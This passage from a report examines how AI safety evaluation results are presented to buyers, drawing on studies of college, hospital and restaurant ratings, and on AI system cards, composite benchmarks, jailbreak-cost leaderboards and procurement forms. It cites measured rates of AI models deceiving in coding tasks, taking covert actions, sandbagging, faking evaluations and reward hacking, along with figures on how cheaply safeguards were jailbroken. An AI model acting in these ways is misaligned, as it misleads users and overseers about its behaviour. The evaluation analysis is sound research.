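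| Change in violation rate | Relative change | Fewer violations per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | Half as many | 2,000 |
| 2% to 1% | Half as many | 100 |
| 0.02% to 0.01% | Half as many | 1 |

In *The Framing Effect of Relative and Absolute Risk* (Malenka, Baron and colleagues, 1993), patients imagined having a serious disease and chose between two equally effective drugs. About 57 percent chose the drug with its benefit stated in relative terms, and about 15 percent chose the one with its benefit stated in absolute terms.

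AI developers report both relative and absolute differences. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. A reader can't tell from that sentence whether the flags fell from 2,000 to 1,000 or from 20 to 10. Anthropic reports an absolute difference for Fable 5.1, whose rate of harmless responses without a system prompt was almost two percentage points below Opus 5's. The rates were 94.67 and 96.34 percent, so Fable 5.1 gave about 46 percent more responses that the graders counted as harmful.

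Neither the absolute nor the relative change is enough alone. One fewer violation per 100 responses is easy to dismiss, but it would mean 10,000 fewer violations a day for a service that handles a million similar requests daily. A relative figure can also hide how little evidence there is. If the old model had 10 violations in 500 tests and the new one had 5 in 500, "half the violations" would be accurate, but the 95 percent interval for the change would run from 83 percent fewer violations to 45 percent more. Assuming separate samples, evaluators would need roughly 2,300 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall in the violation rate from 2 to 1 percent.

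### Words such as "unlikely"

Publishers can describe risks in words instead of numbers, but readers disagree about what the words mean. *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (Knapp, Raynor and Berry, 2004) tested the terms that European regulators recommend for side effects, where "common" means 1 to 10 percent and "rare" means 0.01 to 0.1 percent. Patients who read that constipation was common put their chance of getting it at 34 percent on average, compared with 8 percent among those who saw a number. For pancreatitis, a rare side effect, the averages were 18 and 2 percent.

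Readers of an AI safety report could easily make errors this large in either direction. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI concludes that the release is "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in disallowed or misaligned behaviour, but gives no probability for "unlikely" and no size for "very significant". The United Nations' climate panel defines "unlikely" as a probability of up to 33 percent. A board that would accept a 2 percent chance of a serious increase in violations might well refuse a 30 percent chance, and "unlikely" covers both. Printing the number beside the word would show which the writer meant.

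### Uncertainty and trust

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found that people noticed uncertainty when it was reported, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. This finding is relevant to developers who worry that a wide interval will make people distrust the whole evaluation. The five experiments involved 5,780 people and used figures on topics such as immigration and global warming. One was a preregistered replication with a national sample, and another took place on the BBC News website. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower. A numerical range reduced trust less, which is another reason for a system card to print "2 percent (1.1 to 3.6)" instead of "about 2 percent, though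 this is uncertain".

An experiment with AI predictions found that showing uncertainty can raise trust. Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025), in *Trusting AI*, had 147 people choose moves in scenes from Pac-Man, Minesweeper and a football game. An AI model recommended a move, with or without a visual cue, such as size or transparency, that showed how sure it was. Among participants with negative attitudes to AI, 58 percent trusted it more when they saw the uncertainty, though only 31 percent of them found the cue useful. The cue showed the model's confidence in a single recommendation, not the precision of a safety test, and a wrong move in Pac-Man has minor consequences.

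Higher trust isn't always the right goal, as with Kaufman and colleagues' biased loan model. If a developer has run only 50 tests, an interval from 0.4 to 10.5 percent should make a buyer hesitate. But an honest developer who reports that interval could lose the sale to a competitor who reports only 2 percent from an equally small test. The experiments on public trust didn't ask people to make that comparison.

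## Field studies of published ratings and rankings

Researchers have used records of real choices outside AI, such as college applications and hospital admissions, to find out whether published ratings change what people do. Most of these studies can't separate the effect of how ratings are displayed from the effect of publishing them at all. When a city starts posting hygiene grades in restaurant windows, for example, diners get new information as well as a new format. The clearest evidence about display comes from a magazine that changed the order of a list.

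### College rankings

US News & World Report publishes an annual guide to American colleges. Qian (2012) explains in *Quality Disclosure, Limited Attention and the Availability Heuristic* how the guide's list of national universities changed with the 1996 edition.

| Universities | Before the 1996 edition | From the 1996 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | Numbered by rank | Numbered by rank |
| Next 25 | One group in alphabetical order | Numbered by rank |

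*Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) examined how applications changed when the magazine switched from listing these colleges alphabetically to printing their ranks. Moving up one place increased applications by about 1 percent when the ranks were printed, but had no effect when the list was alphabetical. Readers of the alphabetical list already had data on each college's quality and the method for calculating the rankings, so they could have worked out the approximate order of the colleges from 26th to 50th. The lack of an effect suggests that applicants did not use the data in this way.

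A college may also rise because it has improved, and applicants might notice the improvement without reading the guide. To deal with this, Luca and Smith used changes in the magazine's formula, which can move a college up or down while the college stays the same. For example, Caltech rose from ninth to first in 1999 entirely because of a new method, according to a passage that Friedman quotes in *Rethinking National University Rankings*. In an earlier version of the study, summarised by Qian, the estimate was 2.07 percent more applications for each place a college rose.

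This design isolates the effect of display better than most because the second 25 colleges appeared in both formats, with quality data available each time. The top 25 had printed ranks throughout, so they serve as a comparison group for other influences on applications in those years. The main threat is that something else may have changed around 1996 for the second group only. It is also unclear how the printed ranks reached applicants, since newspapers and colleges could repeat a rank they would not have calculated themselves.

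The earlier version found no statistically significant effect on the share of admitted students who enrolled. Applying to one more college takes little extra money or effort, so it is more like shortlisting a product than buying one.

The page a college appears on may also affect its applications. Meyer, Hanson and Hickman (2017), in *Perceptions of institutional quality*, studied the guides from 2004 to 2013, where the first page of each list always ended at or just before rank 50. Applications dropped by 2 to 6 percent when a college fell out of the top 50, although the magazine's quality score showed no sudden drop at that rank. The effect was stronger in the earlier years, when the printed guide was probably more important. Some of the effect may come from the round number, because a college can advertise itself as "top 50" wherever the page ends.

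Reback and Alter, whose work the American Educational Research Association summarised in 2014, found that entering the top 25 raised a college's applications by 6 to 10 percent, but that its exact rank did not predict applications. The average gain of 1 percent per place could therefore come from large jumps at a few boundaries, with little change elsewhere.

### Hospital rankings

US News also ranks hospitals in each medical specialty and prints a quality score beside each rank. Pope (2008), in *Reacting to Rankings*, compared the rankings with records of Medicare patients in California and a sample of hospitals in other states. When a hospital rose one place in a specialty, it treated 0.88 percent more non-emergency patients in that specialty in the first half of the next year. The average was 120 such patients, so the increase was about one patient. When a hospital rose one place among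 the ranked hospitals in its own state, it treated 6.8 percent more.

Pope also tested whether people followed the rank or the score. In 1998, the University of California's San Francisco hospital scored lower for digestive disorders and dropped from sixth to eighth place, behind the university's Los Angeles hospital. Between 2002 and 2003, the gap between the two hospitals' scores changed by the same amount as in 1998, but their ranks stayed the same. Someone who used the scores would have treated the two changes alike. Across the sample, however, the effect of rank stayed about the same after Pope controlled for the score. People apparently followed the rank and ignored the more precise score printed beside it.

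The main alternative explanation is that a hospital might attract patients by improving, whatever its rank. This is less likely because rank had no significant effect on the number of emergency patients, who have less chance to choose, and the following year's rank did not significantly predict the current year's number of patients. Pope could not determine whether patients or the doctors who referred them were reacting to the rankings.

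The ranking also depended on reputation far more than its formula suggested. According to the magazine, reputation among physicians, death rates and other hospital characteristics each counted for a third. But reputation alone explained 95 percent of the variation in the scores for 2000, and death rates explained less than 1 percent, because reputation varied much more between hospitals. The same could happen in a composite safety score with equal weights. If every model gave safe responses in 98 or 99 percent of weapons tests, but in anywhere from 40 to 95 percent of privacy tests, the score would rank the models almost entirely by privacy.

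### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998, after a television report on dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began issuing a grade card after each restaurant inspection. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, while restaurants below 70 received a card showing their numerical score. Some cities in the county required restaurants to post the card immediately, while others began requiring it months later. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used these differences and the random timing of inspections to compare restaurants with and without cards.

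Before restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. Compulsory cards raised revenue by 5.7 percent for restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent for those with a B, and lowered it by 1 percent for those with a C. These figures combine the effect of disclosing the inspection results with the effect of how they were displayed, because most diners had not known the results before.

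Restaurant inspection scores rose by an average of 4.4 points when posting grade cards was compulsory. Jin and Leslie had to separate this increase from the effects of two changes in the scoring rules, one of which had raised scores by about 8 points in 1997. Inspectors may also have become more lenient, so as evidence that kitchens were actually cleaner, Jin and Leslie reported that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 percent.

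Later research has weakened the evidence for that result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data back to 1983 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the county introduced the cards. The original method also detected the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their comparison with the whole of California, but the decline was not statistically significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. They found that people had cited the illness result in 61 percent of the debates they identified about adopting restaurant grades.

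### A supermarket trial of nutrition labels

In *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020) report a randomised trial of four labels in 60 supermarkets. They put 1.9 million labels on 1,266 food products and analysed about 1.67 million purchases over ten weeks. Nutri-Score, which gives each product a coloured letter from A to E, was the most effective label. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14 percent, but had no effect on purchases of the others, including the least healthy.

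In-store surveys suggested that Nutri-Score did well because it attracted attention and helped people rank products. Dubois and colleagues also found that it worked better in categories where nutritional quality varied more. Random assignment makes the trial strong causal evidence, but it covered only four food categories and was too short to show whether shoppers would keep responding or manufacturers would change their recipes.

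On average, the grocery labels' effects were 17 times smaller than those in comparable laboratory studies. That ratio may not apply to AI, but it is a reason to doubt that real buyers would show effects as large as those found in laboratories, such as the twelvefold increase in the odds of choosing an energy-efficient AI model.

### How rated organisations respond

*Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025) describes a suspicious cluster of Los Angeles restaurant scores at exactly 90 points, the lowest score that earns an A. A restaurant can get a better grade by cleaning its kitchen or by persuading the inspector to overlook a violation. Both can raise average scores, but the cluster points to the second, because cleaner kitchens would raise scores generally without concentrating so many at 90.

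Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, argues that letter grades create a much stronger incentive to manipulate restaurant hygiene scores just below a boundary than publishing the numbers would. The boundary gives restaurants relatively little reason to improve hygiene, probably because inspections are unannounced and restaurants can't aim for an exact score. But once an inspector has counted enough violations for an 89, deducting one point fewer changes the posted grade from a B to an A.

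In 2017 the county introduced an extra 3-point deduction for restaurants with more than one 4-point violation. A restaurant with only two such violations would previously have scored 92 and received an A, but under the new rule it would score 89 and receive a B. An inspector who wants to protect the restaurant's A can still record only one of the two violations.

Grades can also become less informative over time. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project's summary, the study found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistency between inspectors in New York. In Los Angeles, about 70 percent of restaurants already scored above 90 by the end of 1998, so an A did little to distinguish the best restaurants.

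Hospitals and colleges have found other ways to improve their published results. Pope cites research finding that publishing death rates for heart surgery in New York led providers to be selective about patients and left the state with worse results than comparison states. According to Friedman, Emory University admitted in 2012 that it had overstated its new students' test scores and class rankings for about a decade.

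Rated organisations can also choose which results to show. In *Strategic Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2014) examined the websites of 240 American business schools. Of those that mentioned rankings, 72 percent obscured details, for example by writing "top 20" instead of "20th". The Princeton Review publishes an unnumbered list of good schools. None of the 50 highest-ranked schools mentioned being on it, but 30 percent of schools unranked by US News did.

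### Applying the findings to AI models

Many buyers of AI models are organisations, which can run their own tests and calculate their own scores. An estimate such as 1 percent more applications for each place gained in a ranking is therefore a poor guide to how much a safety ranking would affect sales. The direction of the effect may still be the same. College applicants also had time and good reason to study the data, yet the printed order influenced them. Professionals may respond to rankings too. Doctors could account for some of Pope's result, and NBER's *Ranking Affects the Financial Resources of Public Colleges* reports that public colleges' funding rose in response to exposure in US News. A safety ranking would most plausibly affect which models a buyer shortlists.

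Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reports that Leslie warned against applying the restaurant result everywhere. His example was health insurance, where one customer wants low costs and another wants good care at any price. Diners mostly agree that a clean kitchen is better, but buyers of AI models differ in their priorities, as health insurance customers do.

AI models also change faster than hospitals. The hospital rankings used data that were one to three years old at publication, and a developer could replace an AI model several times in that period. That alone would make an annual ranking a poor guide to models. But rated organisations can respond quickly. In Los Angeles, the cards had their full effect on inspection scores by the second quarter of 1998.

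The findings about manipulation probably apply more strongly to AI. Hygiene scores clustered at the grade boundary even though inspectors arrive unannounced and see the same kitchen that serves the diners. An AI developer can train a model on public safety questions and test it repeatedly before release, so the model's score can improve more than its behaviour in use. Publishing the violation rate beside a grade like AILuminate's would show when a developer had only just crossed a boundary, but the patients or doctors in Pope's study seem to have ignored the more precise figure when they had a simpler one.

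Evidence that ratings prevent rare, severe harm is much weaker. The best evidence was the restaurant illness result, but the effect disappears in the closest comparison. Ho and colleagues point out that a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions for food-borne illness, so careful studies can miss even a substantial effect. Serious AI failures may be rarer still. Rankings based on average quality also don't show how buyers would react to one dangerous weakness. Los Angeles inspectors close a restaurant with a severe problem, such as an infestation, regardless of its score.

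The evidence for the effect of warnings is stronger. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that, in a project with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco, posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12 percent for low-scoring restaurants relative to others. A prominent alert, shown only for restaurants with poor scores and high-risk violations, reduced them by a further 9 percent. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one. In New York, according to one of the studies Pope cites, hospitals marked as significantly worse than average at heart surgery lost patients, while those marked as better did not gain any. Another study found no change in market shares.

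A warning shown only for severe failures may therefore influence buyers of AI models more than a grade on every model. But evaluators have to find a failure before they can warn about it, and a dangerous response that occurs once in 100,000 conversations is harder for them to find than cockroaches are for a kitchen inspector.

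## How AI safety results are displayed in practice

Some published charts of AI safety results have been wrong. OpenAI's livestream launching GPT-5 in August 2025 included a slide on "coding deception", where a lower rate is better. The printed rates were 50.0 percent for GPT-5 and 47.4 percent for o3, an older OpenAI model. But o3's bar was about three times as tall as GPT-5's, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. A reader who judged by the bars would have concluded that GPT-5 deceived about a third as often as o3, when the printed rates showed it deceived slightly more often.

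The original slide drew GPT-5's bar correctly but gave the wrong number. OpenAI's corrected chart puts the rate at 16.5 percent, as PC Gamer reports, which fits the original bar. A slide about coding ability had the opposite error. FlowingData points out that its bars for 69.1 and 30.8 percent were equally tall. The numbers on that slide were right, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the same 69.1 percent for o3. A viewer who relied only on the bars or only on the numbers would therefore have been misled by one of the slides. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged wrong bars on one slide and wrong numbers on another in a comment quoted in Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*.

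The coding comparison still had problems after the bars were redrawn. GPT-5 scored 74.9 percent, just above the 74.5 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, but OpenAI had left out 23 of the test's 500 problems because they did not run reliably on its systems. If GPT-5 had failed all 23, it would have scored 71.5 percent. With about 500 problems, each score also has a 95 percent confidence interval of almost four points either way. EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* mentions a complaint that Anthropic's announcement had no error bars.

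Changing a definition can alter a result more than a misprint does, and readers can't see the change on a chart. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5's rate of covert actions in one coding test fell from 57 to 2.1 percent when Apollo later adopted a stricter definition of deception.

Anthropic's charts have had labelling problems too. A reader of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview noticed that one chart seemed to label an honesty rate as a dishonesty rate, which would make the most honest model look the least honest. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card, treats the model's 80.0 percent as an honesty rate, compared with 76.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's list of corrections from the day after publication does not mention the chart. Two months later, the company published a joint card for Claude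 Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within two days it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on several figures. Anyone using the first version could have attributed one model's results to the other.

A chart can also be accurate but support a narrower claim than readers take from it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the model as "our most aligned model to date" and refers to a graph from an automated audit of its behaviour. The text compares Opus 5 only with other Anthropic models, though a buyer might conclude that it is the safest model available. The audit covers behaviour such as deception, not dangerous capabilities. Further down the page, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 at finding security vulnerabilities, though it is much worse at exploiting them.

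There is no evidence that any of these charts changed a decision to release or buy a model.

### One score for many hazards

*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rated 14 models on nine risk dimensions and averaged the results into an overall score, where higher is safer. The overall scores run from 62.1 to 74.9, but the models differ far more on single dimensions. This table shows five of the models and four of the dimensions. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test.

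| Model | Overall | Manipulation | Honesty under pressure | Sandbagging | Weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.9 | 1.1 | 63.9 | 69.3 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 33.3 | 42.7 | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.9 | 4.4 | 75.2 | 80.9 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.4 | 2.2 | 41.3 | 86.4 | 54.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 62.1 | 11.1 | 45.0 | 71.8 | 61.8 |

Kimi ranks first overall, although it ties for last on manipulation. Someone choosing a model for a personal advice service could easily pick Kimi because of its average. If manipulation counted double, GPT-4o would rank first and Kimi third.

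Zhang and colleagues stress that no model ranks first on more than two dimensions, which is true only if ties are excluded. GPT-4o has or shares the best score on four. The table marks the best score in each column in bold, even when that score is low. GPT-4o's 33.3 percent on manipulation is in bold, so a reader who scans for bold type would see a strength where the model failed two thirds of the time. The table also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 above Qwen2.5-72B, although the caption describes an order by overall score and Qwen's is slightly higher.

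*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks 18 models on a scale where lower is safer, so a reader coming from a ranking where higher is safer could mistake the worst models for the best. The ranking also depends on whether testers try to get around the models' safeguards. Meta's Llama models looked robust when asked directly for harmful content, but their failure rates rose at least severalfold under attack, while those of Anthropic's Claude models sometimes fell.

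An average over several dimensions can also depend mostly on one of them, as the hospital rankings did on reputation. In *AcademiClaw* (2026), a set of tasks for AI agents, six models differ by 3 to 10 points on four safety dimensions but by 53 points on the fifth, boundary compliance. A reader who saw only the overall scores might think the leading model was safer in general, when most of its lead came from boundary compliance.

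Some composite scores combine results that are not comparable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses public evidence to rate ten models on seven indicators, as different as privacy and how openly a developer reports its work. Of the 70 values, 13 are estimates. The resulting safety scores range from 0.43 to 0.78, and without the accompanying explanation a reader would probably assume that all ten models had taken the same test. The paper plays down its model rankings for this reason.

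### How many kinds of safety the benchmarks measure

If models that did well on one safety benchmark did well on all of them, a single score would lose little. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with 192 models and eight benchmarks. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question together. For a safety benchmark, the "test-taker" is a model and a "correct answer" is a response that the benchmark rewards:

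P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of passing. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 88 percent when a = 2 and 62 percent when a = 0.5.

The researchers estimated a separate ability for each benchmark. Then, using the 134 models with complete scores, they looked for a smaller number of underlying factors that could explain the differences between models. One factor explained 47 percent of the variation and two explained 69 percent. They chose three, which explained 77 percent.

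| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

How strictly models refused harmful requests was almost unrelated to how truthfully they answered (a correlation of 0.01), so a buyer can infer almost nothing about one from the other. Models that did well on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench tended to do badly (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77) on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful.

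Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that an unweighted average of the eight benchmarks gives extra weight to whatever several similar benchmarks measure and hides the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. For example, a program that refuses every request would pass all five benchmarks that mainly reward refusals and fail OR-Bench-Hard, so it would average 83 percent over those six. A reader might mistake it for a fairly safe and usable model.

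Three scores would be better than one, but safety may not have exactly three parts. One of the statistical checks favoured two factors, and the researchers say they can't cleanly decide between two and three. Refusal strictness and contextual harm also have a correlation of 0.65. The eight benchmarks test only how models respond to written requests, so adding tests of autonomous agents or dangerous capabilities could well reveal more factors. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a separate study, likewise treats safety benchmarks as measures of different harms instead of one shared ability.

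Reporting three scores need not take much testing. The researchers built a 25-question test for each factor, and these short tests ranked held-out models much as the full ones did (correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). The effort of measuring three factors is therefore not a good reason for an evaluator to publish a single score.

### Radar charts in AI papers

Radar charts are still common in this literature, and how much they can mislead depends on the number of axes, the scale and the data. *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark of safety for students, uses radar charts with three axes: sensitivity to risk, emotional empathy and fit with the student. Three axes have only one distinct order, so the designer cannot enlarge a model's triangle by rearranging them. The paper also includes heatmaps of the results for each scenario.

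*StructureClaw* (2026), which tests AI agents on structural engineering, plots each model's rank instead of its score on a radar chart with six axes, including safety. All nine models passed between 94.1 and 100 percent of the safety checks, yet their ranks fill the whole length of the safety axis. Someone who skipped the caption could think that the lowest model had failed almost every check, when it had failed about 18 of 303. The caption warns that the spacing does not represent the size of the differences and that the polygon's area is not an overall score. Ranks show differences of a few points that would be hard to see on an axis from 0 to 100, but printing the percentages beside them would prevent the misreading.

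Zhang and colleagues use radar charts to compare groups of models on six categories. One chart compares open and closed models that can process images. The closed models do better on average in every category, so their polygon is larger whatever order the categories are in. But Qwen3-VL, an open model, is in the top tier with GPT-5.2, above two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Because the chart shows only group averages, a reader could conclude that any closed model is safer than any open one.

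Their table gives the values for all nine risk dimensions, which is enough to calculate a radar chart of the two leading models. Nine axes can be arranged in 20,160 distinct orders. With 10 points as the unit of length and the axes in the order of the table's columns, Kimi's polygon has an area of 167.9 and GPT-4o's has 161.1. If manipulation is instead placed between deception and weapons knowledge, two tests on which Kimi scores above 90,[^] Kimi's area falls to 153.8 and GPT-4o's to 159.8, making GPT-4o's polygon the larger one.

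The full order for the second calculation is deception, sandbagging, evaluation faking, AI research, reasoning under pressure, honesty under pressure, general honesty, weapons knowledge and manipulation.

Either lead is only about 4 percent, which few people would notice by eye. In both versions, they would notice the notch at manipulation, where Kimi's outline almost reaches the centre. For these two models, a radar chart would give a better warning than the average, though a table column gives the same warning and includes the figure.

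### A ranking by popular vote

User votes can also decide which model ranks first. On LMArena (renamed Arena in January 2026), visitors see two models' responses side by side and vote for the one they prefer. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses 135,634 of these votes on 53 models, collected between April and July 2025. Companies use such rankings to choose models, although the votes measure preference rather than safety.

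About 30 percent of the prompts concerned software development and AI, so the overall ranking gives a lot of weight to what programmers like. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner for 79 percent of them. The overall ranking had a correlation above 0.93 with the ranking for applied engineering, but only 0.60 with the ranking for data processing. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. A company choosing a model for data processing could have ruled out some of the best candidates by reading only the overall ranking.

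Voters also missed errors. When only one of two answers to a mathematical question was right, they chose it 74 percent of the time. Unsafe answers may be even harder to recognise, because voters would have to know what harm an answer could do. A high position on a list ranked by votes is therefore poor evidence of safety.

Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets people select topics, double the weight of some and see how the ranking of models changes. Coloured cells show each model's results by topic, and clicking opens the prompts behind them. Ten practitioners, including engineers, a security consultant and a lecturer, used it to choose among ten models for a particular purpose. One dismissed a model's 100 percent win rate because it came from too few votes. Another, choosing a model for teaching mathematics, discounted a poor result on comparing decimals because students could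 do that themselves.

These are sensible ways to read a ranking, but the sessions lasted 45 minutes and had no comparison group, so they can't show that the interface led to better choices. One participant planned to set priorities first and then use the resulting ranking to explain the choice to colleagues. A team could also use the same controls to adjust the weights until its favourite ranked first, so a safety version would need to record the weights and when the team chose them.

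### Cost of an attack and chance of success

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, publishes a leaderboard that ranks AI models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable way past a model's safeguards that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports results for four models. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

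Dollar figures are easy to grasp, and they let a buyer see at once that the models differ widely. The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a lower limit, because the search found no way past their safeguards, so a buyer can't use it to tell which of the two is safer. All the figures, including the $24 one, cover only the cost of a low-effort attacker's search for a way past the safeguards using FAR.AI's own tools, not the cost of carrying out a cyberattack. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many ways past the safeguards.

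Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a separate rate for each test instead of one ranking, so buyers can look up the hazard that matters to them. In November 2026 it listed Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7 percent for chemical misuse, 6.2 percent for biological misuse and 8.0 percent for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. The first two rates are the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards in one attempt, while the third is the share of runs in which the model cheated. The higher reward hacking rate therefore doesn't mean that cheating is the model's worst problem. The front page also shows different tests for different models, so a hurried reader could compare one model's chemical misuse rate with another's reward hacking rate.

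The phrase "one attempt" is easy to overlook, but it matters because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Gemini 4 Neon, the chance over 20 attempts is 1 − 0.943²⁰, or about 69 percent.

| Model | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 69% | 99.7% |
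| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 37% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 25% | 76% |

The number of attempts also changes the comparison between models. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's with one attempt, less than three times with 20 and 1.3 times with 100. A developer worried about casual misuse could reasonably use the first column, but the last is more relevant to one worried about persistent attackers.

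The true chance of success in 20 attempts could be far below 69 percent or well above it, because attempts may well not be independent. If 5.7 percent of requests always get past the safeguards and the rest never do, someone who repeats one request 20 times still has only a 5.7 percent chance. A developer might also notice the failed attempts and block the account. But attackers can learn from failure, and one who finds a universal jailbreak can succeed repeatedly.

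Results from Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026 suggest that success varies widely between people. Participants sent 5.7 million messages and got past the safeguards 157,308 times, or 2.8 percent of the time. Yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded, and they averaged about 133 successes each. If every message had the same independent chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent about 1,260 messages on average, so nearly all should have succeeded, unless most of them sent only a few. Evaluators could avoid assuming independence by reporting the share of attackers who succeed within 20 attempts alongside the success rate for a single attempt.

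## What procurement officers see and what they need

A procurement officer may see none of these charts. Governments rely largely on information from vendors when they buy AI systems, and many US cities and states collect it on a standard form called the AI FactSheet. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote the form. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as a system's design, training data, testing and intended use, and vendors answer in text boxes, in any format. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public-sector organisations use the form.

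### What vendors disclose

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from government agencies. Two researchers scored the FactSheets from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3.

For 21 of the 39 systems, vendors reported no performance results. In 18 of those forms, they mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. Other vendors gave a number without describing the test. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which could mean 9 right answers out of 10 (a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 98 percent) or 900 out of 1,000 (88 to 92 percent). None of the reported tests used public data, so buyers had no common basis for comparing vendors. Vendors rarely reported tests that would reveal potential harms.

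The forms gave more information about what systems were for than about their training data. Of the 39 forms, 16 got the top score for describing intended use and its limits, while 22 got the lowest score for training data. An officer can often learn from a FactSheet what a system does, such as reviewing building permits, but not how often it makes mistakes.

The researchers scored the forms as experts, so they did not measure what an ordinary official would understand. Everyone they interviewed also had some connection to a coalition that promotes disclosure, and vendors outside the coalition may well disclose less.

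### Why vendors treat the form as marketing

The coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so a customer may first learn about a product from the form. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that the aim was to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some vendors answered the question about performance by describing business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time needed to write reports. A city can use that figure to plan its budget, but it also needs to know how many of the reports contain errors.

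Publication also gives vendors a reason to leave out information. Several worried that competitors could get their answers through public records laws. Many vendors also build on another company's model and don't know what data went into it. A buyer can look up the underlying model's safety results in its developer's system card, but the scaffold tests described earlier suggest that those results may not hold for the vendor's product.

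### What officials do with the form

Officials wanted the FactSheet to help them decide whether a system was good enough for their purposes, but they and the vendors acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers. Agencies often rely instead on certificates for security or management, such as SOC 2 and ISO standards. No comparable certificate covers bias or a model's behaviour. One city finance specialist didn't want technical detail and cared only about how a product would solve the problem.

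The form seems to work better as a starting point for questions to the vendor. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official could ask who the reviewers are, how many outputs they check and how often they overrule the system. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form this way. They advise governments not to base a technical evaluation on it, and suggest adding independent audits, pilots or the agency's own tests. The coalition's reviewers mainly check whether a form is complete, so its presence in the registry is not evidence that the answers are accurate.

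### Purchases that skip review

Officials can ask these questions only if the purchase reaches them. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop their own AI, so they depended on outside suppliers.

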